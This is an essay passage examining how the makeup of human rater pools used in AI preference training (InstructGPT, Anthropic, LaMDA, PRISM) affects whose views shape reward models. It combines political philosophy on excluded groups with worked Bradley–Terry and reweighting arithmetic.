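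The argument is somewhat weaker when applied to raters than to slaveholders. A slaveholder stood to lose a fortune, whereas the seven raters who preferred the joke about the man who can't get up gained nothing by it. If anyone in AI training has the kind of power that Anderson worries about, it is the developer. Her remedy also depends on disruption, such as strikes, boycotts and escapes, that stops the powerful from carrying on as usual. She says "Talk is cheap" about the talks that segregationists were happy to prolong. A rating puts even less pressure on a developer, who can outvote it or discard it without giving a reason. Hiring affected raters could at best address the part of her argument that concerns information.

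### What people can know from where they stand

Standpoint epistemology gives a general argument for why the absence of affected people matters. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò uses a textbook definition with three claims: knowledge depends on social position, marginalized people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and research should take account of both facts. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that these claims follow from fairly ordinary assumptions. People learn from what they encounter, and their social position affects what they encounter and what they have reason to look into. For example, a wheelchair user finds out which restaurants have their step-free entrance next to the bins, while other diners could find out but have no reason to.

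Affected people can notice a problem before experts admit it exists, though they may need scientific testing to identify it. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, changed its water source, and within about a month residents were reporting that the water was discolored and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that it was safe. The residents could not have noticed the lead in the water, because lead in water has no color, taste or smell. To prove it was there, they worked with outside scientists, handed out sampling kits to neighbors and had laboratories test the samples.

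A rater who has claimed disability benefits may sense that a chatbot's cheerful advice about an appeal would fail in practice, without knowing which rule it gets wrong. If the rating form only allows a choice between two replies, it records the suspicion without any clue to its cause.

Táíwò accepts the theory but objects to how people usually apply it. He describes a freelance journalist who offered to hand him a story because he is Black and she is not. The story was about a poor, segregated neighborhood. Neither of them had lived in one, and he was a professor. The same facts that made his life different from the residents' lives also made him likely to get the offer. He writes that if he had grown up in such a place, the two of them probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

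He explains this as a series of filters. US immigration law favored skilled workers like his parents, which helped put him in advanced classes at school and later in a university. About 112,000 Nigerian Americans hold advanced degrees, while by his figures 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Someone from the first group who is asked to speak for the second belongs to the right category but lacks the relevant experience. The people an injustice hurts most are also more likely to be in prison, out of work, or among the 44 percent of humanity who had no internet access when he wrote.

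Online raters need an internet connection and a way to receive payment, and they must know the task's language and live in a country where the vendor hires. Suppose a developer wants homeless people's views on how a chatbot should talk about rough sleeping. A vendor may find raters who were once homeless, but it will find very few who are currently sleeping outside. Those who got out of homelessness may differ from those who didn't in health, addiction or help from relatives. Giving more weight to the answers of the few current rough sleepers it finds would magnify whatever is unusual about them.

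The filters don't always favor the best-off, however. Rating is piecework done at home, so it may attract people whose disabilities keep them out of other jobs. How much Táíwò's objection matters depends on whether what got a person into the pool is related to what the developer wants to know. A wheelchair user with a good job and a fast connection can probably judge the party joke as well as any other wheelchair user, but may not know what it is like to depend on a carer whom the state pays for eight hours a week.

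Táíwò thinks that asking the available members of a group is often better than asking nobody, and that it "may well be the best we can do" as long as who gets into the room stays fixed. He would rather change who gets in, as the people of Flint did when they built their own alliance with scientists.

### Deciding who is affected

Both arguments so far treat affected people as a source of better answers. The all-affected principle in democratic theory is instead about their rights, and holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. By this principle, the men's vote in Geneva was flawed because it excluded women, whether or not they knew something men didn't.

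A people can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on that. The all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, appears to solve this problem, but the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that it can't identify the voters in advance, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose farmers in a valley vote on whether to dam their river. If they approve the dam, a village downstream loses its water, so the villagers should have had a vote. If they reject it, nothing changes for the villagers, so they had no claim to a vote.

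Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This removes the circularity, but voters could put almost anything on the agenda, so applying the rule consistently comes close to giving everyone everywhere a vote on nearly everything. He recognized that this was hardly practical.

A general-purpose chatbot comes close to Goodin's extreme case. Its reward model will score millions of replies on subjects that nobody has listed, so at the time of rating, the chatbot might eventually affect almost anyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes people directly involved with AI systems, such as developers, regulators and users, from the much wider set of people the systems affect. Paid rating and user feedback both collect judgments from people who are directly involved. An absent third party,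 such as the dismissed employee, belongs only to the wider set.

In practice, somebody has to draw up a shorter list for each kind of question, and that person has a good deal of power. Adams drew his up badly in 1835, leaving out the enslaved. A developer could treat its first list as provisional and let people apply to join it. That would help only those who hear about the list, so Táíwò's filters would still apply.

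Asking whether a group belongs at all also carries a risk. Yaure (2018), in *Deliberation and Emancipation*, finds this warning in two Black abolitionists, Frederick Douglass and Martin Delany. If a society treats some people's full membership as an open question, reasonable debate requires both sides to offer evidence. But the people who dominate a group can manufacture evidence against it, for instance by forbidding its members to read and then citing their illiteracy.

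Delany first tried reasoned argument, spending nearly half of a book listing what Black Americans had contributed as soldiers, farmers, authors and business owners. He said that if these contributions did not earn them equal rights, nothing could justify anyone's. He then reprinted the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which let a white person claim almost any Black person as a runaway and allowed the accused no defense. Congress had passed it even though the evidence he listed was available.

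The second part of the warning concerns who gets to argue. When Douglass began lecturing, white abolitionists told him to "give us the facts" and leave the philosophy to them. Yaure argues that Douglass's standing was itself in dispute, so an argument from him seemed to assume what it had to prove. He could serve as evidence in the debate but not as a participant. The exclusion was harsher in 1837, when the U.S. House debated whether slaves could petition and no slave could take part.

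In an 1852 speech, Douglass refused to argue that enslaved people were human, because he said slaveholders had already conceded it in their laws. Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a Black man could be put to death, and only two of them carried death for a white man. Douglass said nobody makes such laws for beings who can't be responsible for what they do. Delany doubted that white audiences would see this as more than another argument to dispute.

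Anyone can declare a question closed, including someone with a bad cause, and people disagree in good faith about the standing of some beings, such as fish. Yaure partly answers this problem by arguing that in a society that is even minimally democratic, equality between people is the default, so it is insulting to single out one group to prove what everyone else may assume. This argument protects human groups but doesn't settle the standing of fish.

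Some comparisons are therefore bad ones for a developer to put to a vote. If raters must choose between a reply that treats disabled people as equals and one that debates whether they are, the majority's choice should not settle how the system behaves, however well balanced the pool is. Raters are also somewhat like Douglass in his first job, because they supply reactions while the company decides what "harmful" means and what to do with the results. This arrangement applies to every rater, but someone recruited for their experience of a harm might reasonably expect to help define it.

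### What raters are for

Whether a missing group is a defect in a rater pool depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about something the designers don't know. This evidence can be about facts, including facts about harm, or about what a community thinks, and the two call for different pools. Or raters may hold authority, so that the designers have a reason to act on their decision because of whom they represent, whether or not the decision is right.

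| Raters' role | What a missing group means | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | No defect | People who judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about harm | Lost information | People with many different experiences |
| Evidence about community opinion | A skewed poll | A proportional sample |
| Authority | Lost legitimacy | A random, representative sample |

Where raters only extend the designers' judgment, Coyne considers complaints about diversity misplaced and would even expect the raters to resemble the designers. In Coyne's view, anyone troubled by the result should complain about the designers. Coyne allows an important exception when the designers want to avoid what is really harmful, because they then need raters who can detect harm, not guess what the designers think. Few companies would say they want to prevent only the harms their own staff notice.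 Coyne's argument works best for matters such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or calm, where Coyne thinks a company is entitled to its own taste.

If the raters are supplying evidence about harm, a larger pool does not make up for a missing group. Condorcet's jury theorem shows why. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, but if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Raters who have never used a wheelchair may all overlook the same harm, and hiring another thousand of them won't reveal it.

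Coyne argues that diversity helps here because people in different positions notice different harms. A pool meant to find harms needs some wheelchair users, some deaf people, some recent immigrants and so on, but their numbers need not match their shares of the population. Twenty wheelchair users in a pool of 100 would be far too many for a poll, but for this purpose the only drawback is that the twentieth probably adds little to what the others have reported. The developer must also treat the raters' reports as evidence, because if one rater spots a real harm and nine miss it, a majority vote will record that there was none.

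When raters' judgments are meant to carry authority, the pool has to be chosen differently. Coyne compares raters in this role to a "mini-legislature". Nobody elected them, so their claim to decide rests on being a fair sample of the public, and a pool of 100 with twenty wheelchair users would give that group more votes than its share of the population warrants. Leaving a group out is a defect even if its members would have voted like everyone else, much as the London antislavery convention wronged the women it turned away, however they would have voted.

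Even a strictly proportional sample can leave a small group with little or no influence. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a random pool of 100 has about a 37 percent chance of including no wheelchair users, and if it includes one, the others can still outvote that person. Coyne mentions the view that small minorities should have some guaranteed influence for this reason. The all-affected principle suggests a deeper problem, which is that a sample of the whole public gives each group a say in proportion to its size, even on questions where one group bears nearly all the consequences.

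Companies may be tempted to claim one role for their raters while using them in another. If a developer advertises its raters as the voice of the public but removes those who disagree with its staff, it appears to share responsibility for the system's behavior while keeping nearly all the control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering" and considers it inconsistent to mix authority and extension. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, which people obey both because it tends to find the truth and because its members were chosen at random.

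Coyne advises splitting rating into separate tasks and choosing the role that suits each. Someone must still decide what kind of question a given case raises. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, to be judged by a cross-section of the community. On that view, the joke about the man who can't get up is acceptable if most people find it so, and wheelchair users' reactions count only in proportion to their small share of the community. If the developer treats the same joke as a possible harm, wheelchair users' reactions are some of the best evidence it could get.

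## Who supplies the feedback that AI developers use

Some developers accepted early on that their raters should include affected people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a model to summarize text by learning from human comparisons. They wrote that as models take on tasks where people disagree, the raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. The raters who answered the study's survey leaned white and American. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggested that when a text mostly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. A developer can do that only if it has hired such raters and knows which ratings are theirs.

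### Raters at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2022

OpenAI found InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and tried to assemble a team that covered many of them. This is a sensible workaround, but the question measures confidence rather than group membership, and many people who have never used a wheelchair would honestly say they can recognize an insult to someone who does.

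Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey. Only 17 percent were American, while 22 percent were Filipino and 22 percent Bangladeshi. But about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and all but two had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and roughly half the team is missing from the figures. The survey was anonymous, so OpenAI could not have used it to give any group's ratings more weight.

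Anthropic recruited raters mainly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company invited experienced workers in the United States to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80 percent of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

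Anthropic's researchers later found that the workers had agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Anthropic's data therefore probably kept more dissent and more carelessness than OpenAI's, but it is impossible to distinguish the two from an agreement rate.

Anthropic's pool of raters was narrow even though it kept dissenters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the demographics of 28 workers who supplied more than 80 percent of the company's feedback. All 28 lived in the United States, none was over 54, and one was Black. The company had tried workers from other countries and dropped them because spot-checks suggested lower quality, though it did not study this systematically. Selecting for good writing can also exclude people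 who judge replies well but write plainly, such as some people with a learning disability or those writing in a second language.

Google trained its chatbot LaMDA for safety partly on feedback from 116 American raters. *LaMDA* (2022), by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, reports that 27 percent of them were Black, 9 percent were gay or lesbian, 4 percent were transgender, and about 15 percent reported a disability. But Google promised that nobody would link the raters' survey answers to what they had said, so the survey could not be used to check whether disabled raters judged replies differently.

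### How screening can remove disagreement

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them to provide feedback for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive speech, ranked replies and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared each candidate's flags and rankings with their own and applied a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement.

A hypothetical example shows how a test like this can affect a diverse group of applicants. Suppose 100 people apply, 20 of whom belong to a group that the test material often concerns. To pass, an applicant must match the researchers' answers on at least 30 of 40 items. The 80 applicants outside the group and ten of its members each have an 80 percent chance of matching on any item. The other ten members see insults where the researchers saw none, so each has only a 60 percent chance.

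About 84 percent of the people with the higher chance will pass, compared with about 4 percent of the ten dissenters. That leaves the developer with roughly 67 outsiders and eight or nine members of the group. Nearly all of those members think like the researchers, so the developer has lost almost everyone who could have told the researchers something new about the group's reactions. The group's share has fallen from 20 percent to about 11 percent, which would still look acceptable in a table of demographics.

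OpenAI used a softer cutoff than this and also weighed other evidence. The raters it selected disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons, so the test can't have removed all differences of opinion. But if a candidate spotted an insult that the researchers had missed, the test counted it as a disagreement, even though the team wanted people who were good at noticing sensitive material. Coyne would accept a test like this for raters who extend the designers' judgment, but not for raters meant to represent the public.

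Instructions can have a similar effect on the raters who get through. While InstructGPT's training data was being made, its raters were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations OpenAI reversed that order for most tasks, but it still told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which reply they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. For the joke about the man who can't get up, this means imagining oneself as the person giving the speech. A wheelchair user who followed the rule faithfully would set aside the reaction that made their opinion worth having. (The same instructions did ask raters to consider harm to the people a task would affect most, when two replies were about equally helpful.)

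Raters may also keep their disagreement to themselves, which leaves their actual opinions out of the data. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how researchers collect and combine human labels, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because an unwelcome one could cost them money. Clients often choose workers for their past accuracy, speed and how little they disagree with others, which gives workers a good reason to guess the usual answer. The review also describes a shift toward having people check labels proposed by a model. People tend to approve plausible labels because rejecting them takes more effort.

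### What developers disclose now

Early papers give more detail about raters than later ones. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their choice of values and data, looked for details on how companies hire and prepare raters. It lists these details for InstructGPT but reports that there is no further information for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 give no figures on who the raters are.

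The work has changed since 2022. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Besides comparing replies, paid workers mainly write prompts and work on problems at the limit of what models can do. Specialists in mathematics and coding are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead.

The move toward expert raters is surely an improvement for judging proofs and code, but its effect on moral questions is much less clear. Hiring for credentials selects people with long educations, and a doctor who rates advice about disability benefits may know the medicine without knowing what it is like to lose the benefits. But the company may send such questions to a more general group of raters instead of specialists. Neither company explains in its document who rates what, so an outsider can't tell whether the move toward experts has narrowed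 the range of people judging moral questions.

Academic researchers are not always more forthcoming about their raters. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), an experiment on training chatbots from ratings of whole conversations, collected no demographics from its raters. In response to a standard checklist item on rater demographics, the paper gave 2018 figures for Mechanical Turk as a whole, where 75 percent of workers were in the United States and 16 percent in India. Those figures are a poor guide to who did one particular job, especially if a couple of dozen workers do most of it, as at Anthropic.

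### OpenAI asks a thousand people

OpenAI has also asked members of the public about the principles in its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions the first such effort, pilot studies of around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of another exercise, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. A third of them lived in the United States and the rest in places such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

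Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible replies to each one, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

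The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. It measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained this model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced the reading. The model's reading might therefore match the crowd's views partly because the model had learned what people like.

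An average also gives little information about small groups. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of the participants and agrees with the rankings only half the time, no better than chance, while everyone else agrees 82 percent of the time. The overall agreement rate would still be about 80 percent.

OpenAI next turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against people's explanations. The researcher inferred that participants would want the system to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical. It did not ask the participants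 whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

The most important choice for affected groups came earlier, when OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for future research. This is a defensible way to choose defaults for hundreds of millions of people, but a complaint from six wheelchair users in a crowd of 1,000 would have had little chance of becoming a proposal, however good it was. The exercise gave the public more influence over written principles than ordinary rating does, but mainly on questions where people already agreed.

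### PRISM, a dataset that records its raters

PRISM is the best-known attempt to collect feedback from a varied group and record who they are. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 adults through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and paid them £9 an hour. In November and December 2023, the participants filled in a survey and then talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. The researchers encouraged them to include topics that touched on their values or that people around them would argue about. A code links each rating to the profile of the person who gave it.

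| Rater pool | People described | Nationality or residence | Aged 65 or over | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 21 | 60% US | 0% | 14% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 28 | 100% US | 0% | 18% |
| LaMDA safety raters, 2022 | 116 | 100% US | 4% | 23% |
| PRISM, 2023 | 1,500 | 26% US, 23% UK | 7% | 41% |

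PRISM is larger and broader than the earlier pools, but it is still far from reflecting the world's population. Its participants were born in 75 countries, yet 48 percent lived in the United States or Britain, partly because the researchers wanted a representative sample of each. Of the seven most populous countries, only the United States had residents in the pool. All but two of the participants in Africa lived in South Africa. All participants spoke English, about 65 percent were white, 2 percent were Muslim, and five people were Hindu.

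Even Americans are unevenly represented in PRISM. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) retrained models on PRISM and tried to select a panel from it that resembled American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. With a tolerance of 10 percent on each proportion, the largest panel they could form had 145 people. They also note that public preference data rarely includes demographic details as fine as PRISM's, so the same attempt would not be possible with most datasets.

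Recruiting online doesn't always favor the well-off. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (September 2026) surveyed 465 Americans. About 29 percent earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8 percent of the population by its figures, which the paper describes as normal for platforms like Prolific. Older people were underrepresented, at 9 percent instead of 23. If PRISM's participants are similar, they may include quite a few poor people, but this can't be checked because PRISM's survey asked about employment but not income.

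*PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, invited the same people back, and 530 returned. Of these, 47 percent lived in the United States or Britain, almost the same share as before, so the geographic imbalance did not worsen. But the loss of two thirds of the participants left very few members of any small group.

### Users and people who are offline

Early users were an even narrower group than paid raters, though users are now so numerous that they might make up for what paid pools lack. Most of the prompts given to InstructGPT's raters came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these customers did not represent everyone who used language models, let alone everyone the models affected. The raters usually couldn't see where a customer would use a reply, so they couldn't know who else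 might read it.

Anyone with an internet connection can now use a chatbot, so the range of users must be far wider. But about a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025, most of them in poorer countries, and others are online but don't use chatbots. Even among PRISM's participants, who all did paid work online, 16 percent had not knowingly used a language model by late 2023, though that share has presumably fallen a good deal since.

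User feedback also depends on who chooses to leave it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has about thirty times as many chances to rate an answer as someone who does so once a month, so frequent users probably supply most of the ratings. People who find the answers useless may simply stop coming back, and in the feedback data they look the same as satisfied users who didn't leave a rating. Lambert notes that some developers train on this feedback and others only use it to compare models.

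The feedback button does not prompt users for information about themselves. The company may know a user's age and country from their account, and the conversation may reveal much more, for instance if someone asks about a ramp for their own front door. A developer could search conversations for such clues and work out how wheelchair users rate its replies. Many of those users would object, with good reason, to a company inferring their disabilities to sort their feedback.

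### Three questions to try on the pools

Most of these surveys record age, gender, education and some mixture of ethnicity and country. These categories are useful for spotting large imbalances, but they rarely identify the people a particular question affects. For example, they don't show whether a respondent has been to prison.

If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a random group of 40 people, about the size of InstructGPT's rating team, has about a two-in-three chance of including no wheelchair users. Even if the team did include one, that person would have judged only about one in 40 of the jokes about wheelchairs, assuming the work was shared equally, because most comparisons went to a single rater to limit costs.

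PRISM's 1,500 participants very likely include some wheelchair users, since a random sample of that size would have about 15. But the survey had no question about disability, and participants chose their own conversation topics, so these users may never have mentioned it. Searching the short descriptions that participants wrote of their values would find only those who brought it up there. LaMDA's survey included a question about disability, but it grouped motor, hearing, medical and mental health conditions into one category. About 17 of its safety raters reported a disability, and the published table doesn't show whether any of them used a wheelchair.

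When a chatbot is asked whether prisoners should have to work for a few cents an hour, almost none of the people rating its answer will be prisoners. People serving sentences can rarely open an account with Prolific or Mechanical Turk, or use a chatbot and rate its answer, so no demographic survey is needed to establish their absence. Former prisoners can take part, and a large pool surely has some, but neither PRISM's questions nor the published tables for InstructGPT and LaMDA would identify them. A developer could ask, but a worker who has lost jobs over a criminal record might sensibly decline to tell a company that decides whether to send more work. Some of the missing information therefore protects former prisoners, and a developer that wanted their views would probably do better to approach an organization that represents them than to add a question to its sign-up form.

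Animals can't be raters, so a pool can at most include people who know or care about them. None of the demographic tables records whether a rater has worked in a poultry shed or avoids eating meat. PRISM's descriptions of personal values might identify some raters who care about animals. Animals are more likely to appear in the rules that raters follow. Google's list for LaMDA forbade content that could directly lead to serious and immediate harm "to people or animals". OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT defined harm in terms of people, property, the environment and institutions, and did not mention animals.

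Even Google's rule might not apply when a farmer asks how many hens will fit in a shed, since crowding is ordinary practice and the harm is slow. A rater would most likely treat the question as a request for a number and check the arithmetic, and would be unlikely to label it as a moral question. OpenAI's raters marked about 1 percent of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as requests for a moral judgment.

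## What a reward model learns when a group is missing

A rater pool without prisoners or wheelchair users could still produce the same reward model as a pool that included them. Whether it does depends mostly on how many people are missing and how differently they would have answered. The effect on a single pair of replies is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Turning votes into a score

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives every reply a score and uses the scores to predict how often people will prefer one reply to another. Lambert calls it the backbone of reward modeling. If replies A and B have scores a and b, the formula is:

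P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here exp(a) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Only the gap between the scores affects the prediction. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that about 73 percent of people will choose A, and if A's score is higher by 2, about 88 percent.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With only one pair, the best fit is the gap whose predicted share matches the actual share. If x people chose A and y people chose B, this means that:

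a − b = ln(x / y)

The fitted gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. It is positive if most people chose A and negative if most chose B.

Suppose a developer had used Geneva's suffrage ballots as preference data, with reply A supporting votes for women and reply B opposing them. The men's ballots alone would give a reward gap (A minus B) of ln(13,419 / 17,967), or about −0.29. Adding the women's ballots would change the gap to ln(49,391 / 24,403), or about +0.71.

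| Ballots in the data | Share for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 43% | −0.29 |
| Women only | 85% | +1.72 |
| Men and women | 67% | +0.71 |

The change of sign has a large effect once the developer trains an AI system on the scores. Developers usually reward the system for high scores and subtract a penalty for moving far from its earlier behavior. Under that rule, the optimal system's odds of writing A instead of B are its original odds multiplied by exp(gap / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a system that began by writing A and B equally often would write A about 5 percent of the time after training on the men's ballots and 99.9 percent of the time after training on all the ballots, so in both cases it would be far more one-sided than the voters were.

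A group can also influence how often the system chooses a reply without changing which reply wins. When seven of the ten raters preferred the joke about the man who can't get up, the gap was ln(7/3), or 0.85, and under the same assumptions the system would almost never choose the other joke. When three wheelchair users join the pool and choose reply B, the gap falls to ln(7/6), or 0.15, and the system tells the first joke about 82 percent of the time.

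### How large the missing group has to be

Let q be the missing group's share of the whole population, s the fraction of the group that favors A, and r the fraction of everyone else that favors A. Suppose r is below one half, so that A loses without the group. With everyone included, support for A is qs + (1 − q)r. This exceeds one half, and A wins, when:

q > (1/2 − r) / (s − r)

The numerator is how far A fell short of a majority, and the denominator is how sharply the two sides disagree. The group can help A win only if it mostly prefers A.

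In Geneva, 42.8 percent of men (r) and 84.8 percent of women (s) were in favor, so women had to make up about 17 percent of the voters for a majority in favor, and they made up 57 percent. About 6,500 women voting in the same proportions would have been enough. In Massachusetts in 1895, 32 percent of men and 96 percent of women were in favor. The gap was wider than in Geneva, but the men's opposition was also much stronger, which raised the threshold to 28 percent. Women were only about 7 or 8 percent of those who voted.

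Enslaved people were about 13 percent of the US population in 1860. If all of them favored abolition, including them would have produced a national majority only if about 43 percent of everyone else favored it too. Nobody polled the free population, but support was probably far lower than that, since even the Republican platform that year left slavery alone in the states where it existed. In South Carolina, enslaved people were 57 percent of the population, so they would have formed a majority for abolition on their own.

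By the same arithmetic, adding a small group changes the winner only when everyone else is almost evenly split. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair and every wheelchair user prefers reply B, their votes change the winner only when support for B among everyone else is already above 49.5 percent. If 70 percent of the others prefer A, adding the wheelchair users in proportion lowers that figure to 69.3 percent. Anyone who thinks their absence matters on such a question needs an argument that doesn't depend on the number of votes.

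### When a few people have much more at stake

Suppose 90 raters compare two replies, and each of them would be 1 unit of welfare better off with reply A than with reply B. Ten people outside the pool would each be 20 units worse off with A. If everyone chooses the reply that is better for them, A wins every comparison in the original pool and 90 percent of comparisons when the ten are included. But A produces 90 units of gains and 200 units of losses relative to B, so average welfare across the hundred people is 1.1 units lower with A.

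Including the ten at equal weight doesn't change the winner. To make B win, the developer would have to count each of them more than nine times, because ten people with a weight of nine exactly balance the other 90.

The choices alone would not justify that weight. If each of the ten stood to lose 8 units instead of 20, A would raise average welfare by 0.1, but all hundred people would choose as before. The developer needs other information about the stakes, such as interviews with the people concerned.

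People with weak preferences answer less consistently, so the data contain some evidence of how much people care. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these units of welfare as the scores, someone with 1 unit at stake picks A only 73 percent of the time, while someone who would lose 20 picks B almost every time. A's overall share then falls to 66 percent, and a weight of a little over four is enough to reverse the result. But when the stakes are high, the data no longer show how much people care, because someone who would lose 200 units gives the same answers as someone who would lose 20.

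*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most customers and much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college. Those students are customers too, but the high-income customers outnumber them.

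This doesn't mean developers should always give more weight to the people who care most. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Slaveholders were a minority with intense preferences, and a rule that rewarded intensity alone would have increased their influence too. The example also assumes that a unit of welfare is worth the same whoever receives it. That assumption needs a separate defense because collecting more comparisons can't justify it.

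### Why reweighting cannot fill a coverage gap

Reweighting counts each person's answer in proportion to an assigned weight. The weighted support for A is the total weight of the people who chose A divided by the total weight of everyone in the data. A group with no members in the data adds nothing to either total, so the weight the developer assigns to that group has no effect.

In an appendix to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit. Even if the developer can choose a different weight for every person on every question, the score gap for a question must stay within the range of gaps held by the people in the data. Suppose Geneva's men had belonged to several parties, and 60 percent of the party keenest on suffrage had supported it. No weighting of the parties could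 have raised the gap above ln(60/40), or 0.41, whereas the real gap with women included was 0.71.

An analyst could get around this by weighting individual ballots instead of parties, but would need the women's votes to choose the weight. Counting each man's yes vote about 2.7 times reproduces the combined result, but an analyst who has the data to calculate that number has no need to reweight the men's votes.

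Having a few members of a group is better than having none, but weighting their ratings more heavily makes the results less precise. Suppose a group is 10 percent of the population but only one of the 100 raters belongs to it. That rater needs a weight of 11 to give the group its 10 percent share. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted pool is then only about as precise as an unweighted pool of 55, and the rater's own quirks also count eleven times.

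Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that a training method can protect every group on a list at once, provided that the system knows which groups each user belongs to. The number of comparisons it needs is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so a group of 1 percent requires about ten times as many as a group of 10 percent. The proof assumes that every group's share is above zero and that the raters are a random sample of the system's users, so it doesn't cover third parties who don't use the system, such as the dismissed employee.

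A coverage gap is also hard to notice from the remaining data. Developers commonly judge a reward model by how often it predicts raters' choices, and leaving out the people who would be harmed can raise that score. In the example with 90 raters and ten affected people, a model that always favors A predicts every choice in the original pool, but at most 90 percent of choices when the ten are included.

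### Several replies at once

Head counts fully determine how the reward model ranks replies only when there are two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the replies by their Borda count, a score from an old voting method. A reply's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

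This can give a minority more influence than a majority vote would. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Average share preferring it to the other two |
|---|---|
| A | 60% |
| B | 70% |
| C | 20% |

Although 60 percent of the raters prefer A to B, B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average. If the developer had never recruited the other 40 percent, A would have won easily.

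The effect grows with the number of replies. Suppose the majority ranks A first and B second out of m replies, and the minority ranks B first and A last. B then wins whenever the minority's share is above 1/m. With eleven replies, the rankings of the ten affected people in the welfare example could make B beat A without any extra weight. In this setting, leaving out a small group could change which reply wins, even though the group would have lost a straight vote between A and B.

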